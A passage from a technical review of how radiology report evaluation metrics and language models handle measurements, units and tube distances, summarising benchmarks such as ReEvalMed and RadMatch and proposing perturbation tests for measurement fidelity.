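| RaTEScore | 96.8 | 89.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |
| GREEN | 83.9 | 74.3 | 90.0 | 74.8 |

All nine metrics penalized harmful size and distance errors less than harmful errors overall. BLEU, ROUGE-L, RadGraph, RaTEScore and GREEN gave size and distance errors the highest average score of the 20 categories of harmful error. Four of the aspects count as three categories each, because the results list omitted, invented and inaccurate content separately.

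GREEN was still the only metric that clearly scored the harmless measurement differences above the harmful ones, 90.0 against 83.9. CheXbert scored the harmless ones higher by less than one point, and the other seven metrics scored the harmful ones higher.

The backwards order is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers kept much of the surrounding report in the harmful pairs but often cut the harmless pairs down to the changed words, so that a metric couldn't give a high score just because the rest of the text matched. In the BLEU example, a unit swap in a 60-word report scores 0.96, while an equivalent rewriting in a nine-word sentence scores 0.43. This difference is about as large as BLEU's gap in the table, and most of it comes from the length of the text. Comparing harmful size errors with other harmful errors is fairer because both kinds kept their context, although a size error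 usually changes fewer words than an error such as an omitted finding.

*ReEvalMed* also has only 10 harmful and 10 harmless pairs for size and distance. It describes the harmful ones as a mix of inaccurate, invented and omitted content, so some may delete a measurement instead of changing it.

The published examples all change the value. In the harmful ones, a 3 cm mass becomes 8 or 9 cm, and in the harmless one, a tube "within 1 cm" of the carina becomes "within 0.9 cm". None swaps the unit or rewrites the measurement in an equivalent form, so GREEN's good result on harmless differences may not carry over to 4.3 cm rewritten as 43 mm.

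*ReEvalMed* also tests the effect of small edits more directly, by rewriting four reports at five levels of error severity. Every metric gave a higher score to the reports with one significant error than to those with minor, harmless inaccuracies. The significant errors changed only a few words, as a changed unit would, and the researchers attribute the higher scores to this.

### Asking a language model which differences matter

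Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), who include some of the *ReEvalMed* researchers, used the same 400 pairs in *Beyond Scalar Scores* to test language models as judges. Each model compared the two reports in each pair, listed the differences, and labelled each difference critical, significant or insignificant. A pair counted as harmful if the model labelled at least one difference critical or significant.

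Discrimination is the share of the 200 harmful pairs that the model classified correctly, and robustness is the same share for the 200 harmless pairs. In the one-pass version, the model did everything in a single answer. In the two-pass version, it first listed the differences and then judged each one separately, using criteria for that kind of error.

| Model | One pass: discrimination | One pass: robustness | Two passes: discrimination | Two passes: robustness |
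|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

A model that called every pair harmful would score 100% for discrimination and 0% for robustness, and Qwen3-8B came close to that. In one pass, GPT-5.1 got three of the 200 harmful pairs wrong but 115 of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better balanced, with 17 harmful and 32 harmless pairs wrong. The second pass helped GPT-5.1 but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much worse at accepting harmless differences.

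The scoring rule may understate robustness because, as written, it classes a pair as harmless only if the model lists at least one insignificant difference. A model that correctly treated 43 mm and 4.3 cm as identical, and so listed no differences, would get no credit. Both of MedGemma-4B's one-pass results were below 50%, which suggests many of its answers fell into neither class.

#### A shortcut in the benchmark

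Lu, Li and colleagues also tested metrics that return a score instead of a list. For each metric, they counted a pair as harmful if it scored below a cut-off, which they chose to make the lower of the two accuracies as high as possible. GREEN reached 53.5% for discrimination and 41.5% for robustness. CRIMSON had the best balance, with 75.0% for discrimination and 80.5% for robustness. In this 2026 metric, a language model compares the abnormal findings in two reports and weights errors by their clinical significance.

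BLEU scored 19% on both, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the harmful pairs kept more of their original text and so usually got higher BLEU scores. Reversing the rule, so that a *high* BLEU score meant a harmful pair, would get about 81% of both kinds right. That is slightly better than CRIMSON, even though the reversed rule uses no medical knowledge. A judge could do well on these pairs partly by responding to the length of the text, so high accuracy isn't enough to show that it understands which errors matter.

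#### Size and distance on their own

The accuracies in the table cover all 12 aspects together, and the published results don't break them down by aspect. My guess is that if GPT-5.1 handled measurements as it handled the other aspects, it would catch almost every swap to 4.3 mm but would often flag 43 mm as well.

The only separate finding on size and distance concerns a small model that Lu, Li and colleagues trained. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 create 4,000 report pairs, half harmful and half harmless, and trained MedGemma-4B on them. Its one-pass results rose to 75.5% for discrimination and 80.0% for robustness. A two-pass version was more tolerant, at 66.5% and 90.5%, but CRIMSON remained better at detecting significant size and distance errors. The benchmark has 10 such pairs, so a few cases could account for this difference.

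The training pairs may not teach much about numbers either. If all categories are the same size, only 200 of the 4,000 pairs concern size or distance. A clinician reviewed 400 pairs from the whole set and flagged 28. One of these was labelled as a harmless change of size, but the edit only turned "normal heart" into "normal heart size". The test is also not fully independent of the training. Claude analysed the *ReEvalMed* test pairs before writing its instructions for each kind of error, although the researchers forbade it to reuse or paraphrase those pairs.

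### RadMatch: storing the value and the unit

The metric in *RadMatch* handles numbers more explicitly. A language model splits each report into single findings and stores every measurement as a value, a unit and a category, so a "2.3 cm cyst" becomes 2.3, cm and size. The model then pairs findings that describe the same thing in both reports, and the metric grades the differences as major or minor using both fixed rules and the model's judgement.

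The rules depend on the category:

- **Count:** any difference is major.
- **Ratio**, such as a 50% narrowing of an artery: a difference of more than 30% is major.
- **Attenuation**, the density of tissue on CT: a difference of more than 20 Hounsfield units is major, as is one that crosses a boundary between tissue types.
- **Size:** the software flags a difference that is both more than 20% and at least 2 mm, or a size that the generated report leaves out. The language model then decides how serious it is.

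The model's instructions list clinical size limits for many structures, such as 6, 8 and 15 mm for lung nodules. A size difference that crosses a limit is major. So is a difference of more than 20% and at least 2 mm in a lesion that doctors follow by its size, such as a mass or an aneurysm. Only major differences add to the error count, though minor ones are still recorded.

A limit in millimetres makes sense only if the software first converts both sizes to the same unit, so that 4.3 cm and 43 mm count as equal. The table shows how the written rules apply to other changes.

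| Reference → generated report | Difference | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule, 13 → 11 mm | 2 mm, 15% | No error |
| Mass, 3.0 → 4.0 cm | 10 mm, 33% | Major |
| Nodule, 4 mm → 4 cm | 36 mm, 900% | Major |
| Simple liver cyst, 20 → 30 mm | 10 mm, 50% | Minor |
| Nodule, 5 → 6 mm | 1 mm, 20% | Unclear |
| Tube above carina, 4.3 cm → 4.3 mm | 38.7 mm, 90% | No specific rule |

This approach combines a percentage tolerance, a fixed distance and action thresholds, which avoids some of the problems each has alone. For example, a 1 mm disagreement over a 3 mm nodule isn't penalized, because it is below 2 mm and both sizes are on the same side of every action threshold. For the 5 mm nodule, the difference is too small for the software to flag, but it crosses the 6 mm threshold that the language model is supposed to treat as major. The published description leaves unclear which instruction takes precedence.

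#### Numbers that RadMatch can miss

The last row of the table shows a bigger gap, because tube distances are the most common measurement in chest X-ray reports. Under the instructions, a distance that locates something, such as an aneurysm 4 cm above the point where an artery divides, belongs in the category "other" and never in "size". By the same logic, a tube's distance from the carina also belongs in "other", which has no limits. Separate instructions on location make it a major error to put the tip of a device in a different structure, but a tube 4.3 mm above the carina is still in the windpipe. The language model may well flag the change, but its instructions don't specify how large a difference matters.

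RadMatch leaves some other numbers out of the comparison. It ignores recommendations, so it would miss ReXErr's unit swap in the advice about a feeding tube. It also stores only current sizes. If a lesion "decreased from 8 mm to 5 mm", RadMatch keeps the 5 mm and records the change as an improvement, so a report that misquoted the earlier size as 18 mm would get the same score.

A size that appears only in the generated report doesn't count as an error either. This is fair when a model measures a nodule that the radiologist described only as "small", but an invented size for a real finding also isn't penalized whenever the reference gives no number.

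RadMatch penalises missing sizes, so a model can't avoid measurement errors by never giving a measurement. On abdominal CT, NV-Reason-CT correctly identified 1,852 findings that had a size in the reference, but gave a size for only 13 of them. nnFoundationViT gave most of the sizes but got only 58% right. A metric that checked only the numbers present in the text could rank NV-Reason-CT above nnFoundationViT.

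### Which planted errors radiologists consider significant

*RadMatch* introduces MetricEval-BodyCT, a benchmark built from 100 chest and abdominal CT reports, to test metrics on longer reports with more measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each report three times and planted between zero and seven errors in each version. Two radiologists read every version without knowing which errors it contained, logged the mistakes they found, and judged whether each would change the patient's care or follow-up.

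The developers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the 1,582 errors they logged as significant. Trivial errors that nobody had planted don't explain the low share, because the radiologists found only three mistakes in 32 readings of the versions with no planted errors. An error that looks serious to the person or model planting it may not matter much to a radiologist.

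The two radiologists also disagreed about the significance of errors. The benchmark measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the reports in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Tau between the radiologists' counts was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant errors. RadMatch's count of significant errors had a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists' count, and CRIMSON's score had a tau of 0.35 with it.

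Measurement errors were an exception. The two radiologists' counts of wrong measurements agreed at 0.82, as closely as their counts of invented findings. Radiologists can judge fairly objectively whether two reports give the same size, although the importance of a difference is more subjective.

The metrics tracked these errors poorly:

| Compared with the radiologists' count of | Other radiologist | RadMatch | CRIMSON | GREEN | RadFact |
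|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented findings | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Wrong measurements | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

RadFact, which checks whether each statement in one report follows from the other, did best on measurements, but its agreement was still weak. The bottom row doesn't prove that the metrics overlook wrong numbers, because each metric gave a single score for the whole report and wrong measurements were a small share of all errors. Even if a metric caught every wrong measurement, its score would mostly reflect the invented findings. The number of wrong measurements also varied between versions in only 18 of the 100 studies.

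A better test would compare RadMatch's count of wrong measurements with the radiologists' count. RadMatch's records make this possible, but the published evaluation doesn't include it. The evaluation does include a review of RadMatch's decisions on 60 other studies, in which radiologists agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors of some kind. But they changed the grade of 12 of the 44 differences within matched findings that it had graded as major or minor. These results don't separate measurements from other details, such as location and severity.

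Replacing the open model Gemma 4 with a stronger one, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, barely changed RadMatch's agreement with radiologists. Storing each finding separately didn't improve agreement by itself either. When the developers simply asked Gemma 4 how many significant errors a CT report contained, its answers agreed with the radiologists at 0.42, close to RadMatch's 0.45. Unlike a single number, the stored record lets a user look up which measurement caused a penalty.

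The benchmark doesn't include measurements rewritten in equivalent forms. Claude Opus 4.8 changed the style of each report but had to leave the measurements unchanged unless it was inserting an error. The results therefore can't show whether a metric would penalise a correct conversion, such as 4.3 cm to 43 mm.

### CRIMSON, CLEAR, VERT and CTest-Metric

Other recent metrics and tests also provide little direct evidence on numbers. CRIMSON did well on the *ReEvalMed* pairs and came second to RadMatch on significant errors in CT reports, but it did badly in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026). That comparison used RaTE-Eval, in which experts had scored reports on nine types of scan from 0 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, CRIMSON's agreement with the experts was 0.30, compared with 0.43 for GREEN. CRIMSON's developers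 designed it for chest X-rays, which may explain the difference. A metric's rank on one collection is a poor guide to its rank on another, and none of these rankings separates measurement errors from other errors.

VERT, the metric that Bologna and colleagues propose, reached 0.45 on the same test. It prompts a language model to list errors in GREEN's categories and give the report an overall accuracy score. There is no category for measurements, so no fixed rule determines how much a wrong tube distance lowers the score. Adding a scoring formula or a rubric to the prompt reduced agreement with experts in most of the team's trials, but those trials covered whole reports, and a fixed rule might still be more reliable for a tenfold unit error.

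Bologna and colleagues also planted errors to see whether the metrics counted them correctly. They tested only invented and missing findings, because those were the most common errors in their data. VERT's sensitivity to a changed value or unit is therefore untested.

CLEAR compares reports on a fixed list of chest conditions and the details given about each one. A wrong number can affect the result only if it describes a listed condition, so CLEAR is better suited to detecting errors in lesion size than in tube position.

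CTest-Metric is a framework for testing metrics on CT reports. According to *RadMatch*, the framework's expert judgements apply to whole reports, not individual errors. CTest-Metric can show whether a metric's scores broadly agree with expert judgements, but not whether one wrong measurement changed a score.

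## Does a model's output follow the measurement it is given?

A tester can check whether a model takes its numbers from the findings by changing a measurement and running the model again. Suppose the findings describe a 5 mm nodule and the impression repeats "5 mm". The model may have read the number, or it may have written a common size, and scoring the finished report doesn't show which. If the tester changes the findings to 6 mm and the impression changes to 6 mm too, a lucky guess is much less likely.

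### Changing a size in the findings

Suppose a model drafts impressions from findings that describe a single solid lung nodule in a patient without risk factors, for whom the Fleischner guidelines recommend a follow-up scan at 6 mm but not at 5 mm. The tester writes versions of the findings that differ only in the nodule's size, collects an impression for each, and calculates three scores:

- **Carry-over rate:** of the impressions that give a size after a value change, the share that give the new value for the right object. "0.6 cm" counts as 6 mm.
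- **Rewriting stability:** the share of equivalent rewritings, such as 5 mm to 0.5 cm, that leave the conclusion and the advice unchanged.
- **Threshold response:** the share of changes across an action threshold after which the advice changes to match the new size.

Impressions often leave out the size of a small nodule, so the tester should count omissions separately. A more worrying result is an impression that still gives the old size after the tester has changed every mention of it. The model may have memorised the report, which is possible with public collections such as MIMIC-CXR, or it may have written a typical value. The prompt should also include the guideline. Otherwise, the tester could mistake a model that lacks the guideline for one whose output doesn't depend on the size.

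The results below are invented. They cover 100 reports of 5 mm nodules, and every impression gives a size.

| Change to the findings | What the tester counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm → 6 mm | Impression gives 6 mm | 98 | 95 |
| 5 mm → 0.5 cm | Advice stays the same | 99 | 70 |
| 5 mm → 6 mm | Advice changes to CT in 6 to 12 months | 10 | 80 |

Model A copies the measurement into its impressions, but the measurement has little effect on what it recommends. At least 88 of its impressions mention a 6 mm nodule without recommending the follow-up scan. Its rewriting stability of 99% is not evidence that it uses the measurement, since a model that always wrote "no follow-up needed" would score 100%.

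Model B looks much better on threshold response, but its advice also changes in 30 reports when only the form of the number changes. Some of its 80 correct changes could therefore be caused by different wording.

This kind of instability occurs in real models. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it gave a different answer to 14.1%. The model was about as sensitive to paraphrasing as to the gender change, so the gender result alone is not good evidence of bias. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted change with a harmless one that alters a similar share of the text. They also suggest running the unchanged prompt several times, because many models choose their words partly at random.

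For nodules, the harmless change is to rewrite the measurement in an equivalent form. Changing 3 mm to 4 mm is another useful control because it alters the value but should leave the advice the same.

The full test is a proposal. No published study seems to have altered a size in the findings and scored the impression in this way, but several studies cover parts of the test.

### RadBloomz and the largest lymph nodes

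A well-known mistake in impressions is to copy a number correctly but misstate what it means. Karn, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *shs-nlp at RadSum23*, describe an example from RadBloomz, a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on 1.4 million radiology reports. RadBloomz came first in the text-only part of a 2023 competition for writing impressions from findings.

The findings in this case described two clusters of enlarged lymph nodes. They identified the one beside the aorta as the largest, at 6.7 by 4.4 cm, while the other, near an artery in the pelvis, measured 4.7 by 4.6 cm. RadBloomz wrote that the pelvic cluster was the largest, at 4.7 by 4.6 cm.

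The dimensions and the location match the findings, so software that only searched the findings for each number would accept the sentence. The only error is the word "largest", but it could mislead a doctor at the next scan. If the cluster beside the aorta still measured 6.7 cm, the largest cluster would seem to have grown by 2 cm.

Karn and colleagues attribute such errors to difficulty in comparing numbers or connecting them to the right concepts. They don't report how often these errors occur, and one example can't show which explanation is right. It could help to change the input, for instance by reversing the order of the two clusters to see whether the model simply chooses the one mentioned last.

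### Reading and comparing numbers in real reports

Newer models are much better at finding the largest measurement in a report. Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, tested four models on chest CT, PET, bone density and ultrasound reports, with 300 reports of each type. The models had to extract a number in three tasks and apply a rule stated in the prompt in three others. Two reviewers determined the correct answers from the reports.

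The table shows accuracy. A T-score measures bone density, and SUVmax measures how strongly tissue absorbs the tracer in a PET scan.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 distilled Llama 8B | o1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lung nodule | 95.3% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Widest bile duct diameter | 86.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Lowest T-score | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
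| Any abnormal area with SUVmax above 5? | 62.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| Osteoporosis? | 79.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilated bile duct? | 96.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

The bile duct rule involves some arithmetic, because the normal limit is 6 mm up to age 60 and rises by 0.1 mm for each year after that. But Llama's 96.0% is less impressive than it looks. Only 41 of the 300 patients had a dilated duct, so always answering "no" would score 86%.

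Llama's most common error in any task was a numerical hallucination. In 75 PET reports, it assumed SUVmax values that the reports didn't contain. It correctly classified 97% of the reports with a value above 5 but only 33% of those without one. The reviewers found no arithmetic or comparison errors by o1-mini or GPT-5-mini. These two models' mistakes mostly involved medical knowledge, such as confusing one bile duct with another or reading an image number as a measurement.

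Nowroozi and colleagues also asked the models to return only the extracted number. Llama's accuracy on T-scores fell from 98.7% to 37.3%, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 99.0%. Part of Llama's drop may be due to stricter scoring, which marked a correct number as wrong if it came with extra words.

These results make it unlikely that an inability to read sizes explains why current models fail to carry them over. However, the researchers didn't alter any numbers, and each question told the model which number to find, whereas a model writing an impression has to decide which measurements matter.

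#### The same values in different formats

In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers stay stable when the same measurements are rewritten. They presented the vital signs of 200 hospital patients as a structured list, in a fixed sentence, and in phrasing borrowed from real clinical notes, then asked 17 models the same questions about each version.

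| GPT-5's accuracy | Structured list | Fixed sentence | Phrasing from real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one value | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Finding when a value was highest, lowest or past a limit | 86.7% | 84.8% | 72.2% |
| Counting the records that meet a condition | 78.6% | 79.6% | 62.2% |

GPT-5 could find a value in any format, but it had more trouble using values in realistic notes than in a list. Its accuracy on the middle row was 14.5 percentage points lower with the notes, so at least 14.5% of its answers changed even though the measurements were the same.

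In a separate trial on counting questions, abbreviations and missing units caused most of the errors, while changes in punctuation had little effect. Removing a unit also removes information, so the reworded question isn't strictly equivalent to the original.

The test itself may account for some of the decline. The realistic notes were at least twice as long as the other versions, and in a manual check of 100 of them, only 96% preserved the measurements correctly. All the formats keep values in their original units, so the results don't cover conversions such as 4.3 cm to 43 mm.

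### Changing vital signs, doses and laboratory units

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) is the published test most similar to changing a size in the findings. It changed one vital sign at a time in 1,001 admission notes for intensive care patients. Eight models then predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. Raising a heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute, for example, should increase the predicted risk.

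The researchers used the full notes and short versions with only vital signs and basic facts such as age. The table gives the averages for the eight models.

| After a vital sign changed | Full notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk moved in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |
| Prediction switched between death and survival | 4.4% | 21.9% |

Moving the risk up or down at random would get the direction right about half the time, so the response in full notes was real but weak. Other information in the notes may have outweighed the altered number. This is sometimes appropriate, because a single abnormal heart rate may add little to the risk of a patient whose other signs are good.

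Phi4-14B moved its risk estimate in the expected direction in 73.1% of full notes, more often than any other model. But like the invented Model A, it rarely changed its prediction, switching in only 0.9% of those notes. Its accuracy was 28% in a group where 7% of patients died, so it must have predicted death for most of the survivors.

*DeVisE* can test only the direction of a change, because nobody knows how much a higher heart rate should raise one patient's risk. *Vital Trace* (2026) has the same limitation. It describes a test that replaces abnormal values with healthier ones, for example by raising oxygen saturation from below 92% to 95%, and checks whether the predicted risk falls. A nodule guideline allows a stricter test because it specifies what the advice should be after the measurement changes.

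Some questions about drug doses also have an answer that can be calculated. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would alter the answer. In one example, a model changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg in a question about the starting dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. If the dose is a fixed amount per kilogram, it should double. But letting the model choose the change makes the test easier, because it may pick one it already handles well. A tester could avoid this by choosing the weights in advance.

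#### Units that differ by more than a decimal point

A unit error can make a laboratory value wrong by much more than a factor of ten. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which examines medical calculations by language models, gives the example of entering a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L into a formula that expects mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that doctors measure to assess the kidneys. The correct input is about 1.5, so 134 is almost 90 times too large. A tester could give a model the same creatinine level in each unit and check whether the calculated result stays the same. This test, which is also a proposal, would apply rewriting stability to laboratory values.

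If a measurement has no unit, the best response may be to ask for it. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) reports how older models, including GPT-4o, responded to "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" A level of 25 mg/dL is dangerously low, but 25 mmol/L is about 450 mg/dL and dangerously high. The two emergencies need opposite treatment, yet none of the models' responses included a question about the unit.

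### Changing the scale of an image

Yao and colleagues put the pixel spacing in MedVision's prompts as text, so a tester could change it without altering the image. If the prompt gives 0.4 mm per pixel in both directions instead of 0.2 mm, every length should double and every angle should stay the same. A model that doesn't use the spacing would output the same length both times.

A second version would halve the image's width and height in pixels and double the stated spacing. The physical length would stay the same, so the model's answer should too. A tester needs both versions because a model that ignores the spacing and writes a typical length would pass the second one. Both versions are proposals, and neither can test a model that never receives the spacing.

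In a related experiment, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026, *Ill-Posed by Design*) asked 12 models with downloadable weights to estimate the dimensions of everyday objects from photographs. The researchers had measured the objects with a tape. In one test, they masked everything except the object and enlarged or shrank it, so that it looked 2.33 times as large in one picture as in the other. Estimates should grow by the same factor if they depend only on apparent size, and stay the same if they ignore it. The models' estimates changed, but not consistently in the right direction.

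Ignoring the zoom could be sensible in this experiment because a photograph doesn't show an object's true scale, but it would be an error for a medical image with a fixed pixel spacing.

Meivar and colleagues also asked ChatGPT 5.5 the same questions without the photographs. On 331 questions about cluttered scenes, it came within 10% of the true size 36.9% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the best models that saw the pictures and 39.3% for a person. ChatGPT 5.5 may simply be a stronger model, but the result shows how well a model can do by knowing typical sizes, such as the usual height of a microwave. Tests of tube distances should therefore include a model that sees no image, for the same reason that they should include a constant answer of 4 cm.

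#### Two images from the same scan

Medical imaging also has a counterpart to equivalent rewriting: a CT scanner can process the same raw data into a softer or sharper image without changing the actual size of a lung nodule. In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026), switching between the two changed software measurements of 155 nodules by an average of only 0.27 mm, but eight of the nodules (5.2%) crossed a size limit in the Fleischner guidelines. In a larger group, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a limit, while none above 10 mm did.

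If a tester alters an image and the recommended care changes in 5% of cases, the tester can't assume that the model responded to the alteration, because harmless differences in processing can change the recommendations just as often.

### Hiding, removing or swapping the image

If a model writes the distance from the tip of a tube to the carina without seeing an X-ray, that number is a numerical hallucination. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes several ways to test whether answers depend on the image: replacing it with a plain grey one, shuffling pieces of it, leaving it out, or substituting a similar image with a different correct answer. Shuffling would suit tube distances well because the tip and the carina might still be recognisable, but the distance between them would no longer mean anything.

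Results for other kinds of question suggest that these tests are necessary. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports an audit of nine systems. A text-only model came within 5.7 percentage points of the most accurate system. Three of the nine ignored the image, one was unstable, and five used it for only some findings.

In the audit, the researchers hid either the relevant part of the X-ray or an irrelevant part. Hiding an irrelevant part is a control, because a model may react to the patch itself rather than the missing evidence. The researchers also substituted X-rays from other patients with the same label. This swap is more informative for a tube distance, which should usually change, than for a finding such as pneumonia, where the correct answer stays the same. If one patient's tube is 2.5 cm above the carina and another's is 6 cm, a model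 that writes "4.3 cm" for both isn't measuring the distance in the image.

Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, applied a similar approach to report generation. They used two collections of chest X-rays, including MIMIC-CXR, in which boxes mark the location of each finding. They covered selected boxes and compared eight models' reports before and after. The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of shortcut:

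- **Direct shortcut:** the model still reports a finding after the researchers have covered the evidence for it.
- **Contextual shortcut:** the model becomes worse at detecting a visible finding after the researchers have covered other abnormalities.

Shortcut behaviour varied widely between models and collections, and the models that wrote the best reports weren't always the ones that relied most on the relevant part of the image. A high report score is therefore weak evidence that the model used the relevant part of the X-ray.

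*SHOVIR* tests categories of finding, not distances. A version for measurements, which is also only a proposal, would cover the carina and check whether the model still wrote "4.3 cm". The covered area would have to be large, because a careful reader could estimate a hidden carina's position from the surrounding airways.

Another test pairs a patient's text with the wrong image and checks whether the model detects the mismatch. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of these mismatches, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%. These models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

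Asking a model to explain how it obtained a distance is not a reliable substitute for these tests. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* that such explanations can sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

### Choosing between a true and an altered sentence

A model that can't write a precise distance might still recognise one. A tester could show it an X-ray with two sentences, "the tube ends 4.3 cm above the carina" and "the tube ends 5.8 cm above the carina", and ask which is correct. This numerical test is a proposal, but *NAST* (2026) used the same format to study negation. Seven medical models had to choose the sentence that best matched an image, and all of them did worse when the sentences were negative.

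Random guessing between two sentences is right 50% of the time, but a model could do better by always choosing the more typical distance. To prevent this, the tester can use pairs of patients. If one patient's tube is at 4.3 cm and the other's is at 5.8 cm, the tester gives the model the same two sentences with each X-ray. Always choosing 4.3 cm is then right for one patient and wrong for the other. If the tester counts only pairs in which the model gets both patients right, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

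### When the input is wrong

A model can score 100% for carry-over, rewriting stability and threshold response and still write false reports, because all three scores compare the output only with the input. If a radiologist dictates "5 cm" for a 5 mm nodule, the model will recommend care for a 5 cm nodule. If an image file records twice the true pixel spacing, a model that converts pixels perfectly will report every length at twice its real size.

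A model can also follow its text prompt when the image shows that the prompt is wrong. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), models outlined growths called polyps in images of the bowel, using a text prompt that described each polyp's size. Changing the word from "small" to "medium" roughly doubled the average outlined area, and changing it to "large" roughly doubled it again. When the prompt described a small polyp as "large", the outline included a lot of tissue outside the polyp.

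A tester who gives a model both an X-ray and a written distance must decide in advance which source the answer should follow. A changed distance in an old report should affect the answer if the task is to summarise the findings, but not if the task is to measure the current X-ray. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) examines how models respond to altered medical evidence. It includes prompts with no evidence and prompts that tell the model to be sceptical. Without evidence, the model has to answer from its training, and the tester can use that answer as a baseline to judge how much the altered text changed the output.

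The scoring should also account for outputs that flag a doubtful measurement. If the findings put a tube 4.3 mm above the carina, a model might write "4.3 mm as stated; please check the unit". A score that only checks whether the number was carried over would treat this the same as copying the number without comment, although the warning is more useful to a doctor.

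## What can be judged without a clinical reference?

A doctor reading a report often does not have the image, and software that checks reports usually receives only the text. Without the image, they cannot repeat the measurements, but they can still check whether the numbers are consistent with each other and with the surrounding text.

| What to check | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Repeated values | The findings give 4.3 mm and the impression gives 4.3 cm for the same tube |
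| Arithmetic | The report gives a ratio of 1.01 for speeds of 84 and 269 cm/s |
| Possible sizes | A breathing tube ends 43 cm above the carina, which is longer than the windpipe |
| Units | A nodule "grew slightly, from 8 mm to 9 cm" |
| Conclusions | The findings say a ratio of 0.80 means no narrowing, but the impression says the artery is narrowed |

The arithmetic and conclusion examples come from real hospital reports. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the errors that its software found and physicians confirmed. Each report describes an ultrasound scan of the neck, in which doctors compare the speed of blood in the internal and common carotid arteries.

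The first report lists peak speeds of 84 cm/s in the internal artery, 83 in the external and 269 in the common. The internal-to-common ratio should therefore be 84 ÷ 269, or 0.31. The reported ratio of 1.01 is 84 ÷ 83, so the writer may have divided by the wrong artery's speed or listed the speeds in the wrong order. A reader can tell from the text that something is wrong, but not which number to correct.

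A number can also show that a word is wrong. Another report placed a catheter tip 3 cm below the carina and said it was in the inferior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the lower body. The large vein at that height is the superior vena cava.

### Numerical errors planted in reports

Salam, Stüwe and colleagues tested how well language models find such mistakes in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (2025). They prepared 120 reports, 30 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They planted 397 errors in 100 of the reports, two to seven in each, and left the other 20 unchanged. Seventy-six of the errors were numerical: transposed digits, misplaced decimal marks, miscalculations and wrong units. They prompted the models to look for these mistakes.

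| Model (June 2024 version) | Numerical errors found | Conflicts between findings and impression found | Interpretation errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 82% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 75% | 65% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76% | 62% | 67% |
| Average | 88% | 73% | 70% |

Numerical errors had the highest average detection rate of the five error types in the study. GPT-4o missed about four of the 76. Four models also read 20 unchanged reports each, and the only false alarm in those 80 checks came from Llama 3, which wrongly corrected the name of a vertebra.

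A detector that never sees the image could hardly reach 88% unless nearly all the planted numbers left a clue in the text. Wrong units, misplaced decimals and miscalculations often leave one. A transposition such as 4.3 cm to 3.4 cm may not, but the published results don't separate transpositions from other numerical errors. The 88% is therefore good evidence of how well the detector handles numbers that look wrong or contradict other text, but weak evidence of how well it handles believable changes in value.

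The study also includes an accidental test of equivalent rewriting. One of Mixtral's suggestions was to change a kidney stone's size from 9 × 13 mm to 0.9 × 1.3 cm because the rest of the report used centimetres. The researchers did not count this as a false alarm because the output labelled it a suggestion. In their paper on RadCoT, Li and colleagues class unit inconsistencies as formal defects with little direct clinical consequence. That is fair for the kidney stone, whose size stays the same, but not for a change from 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm, which makes the measurement ten times smaller. A checker therefore has to convert the units before deciding whether an inconsistency matters.

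### Impossible findings

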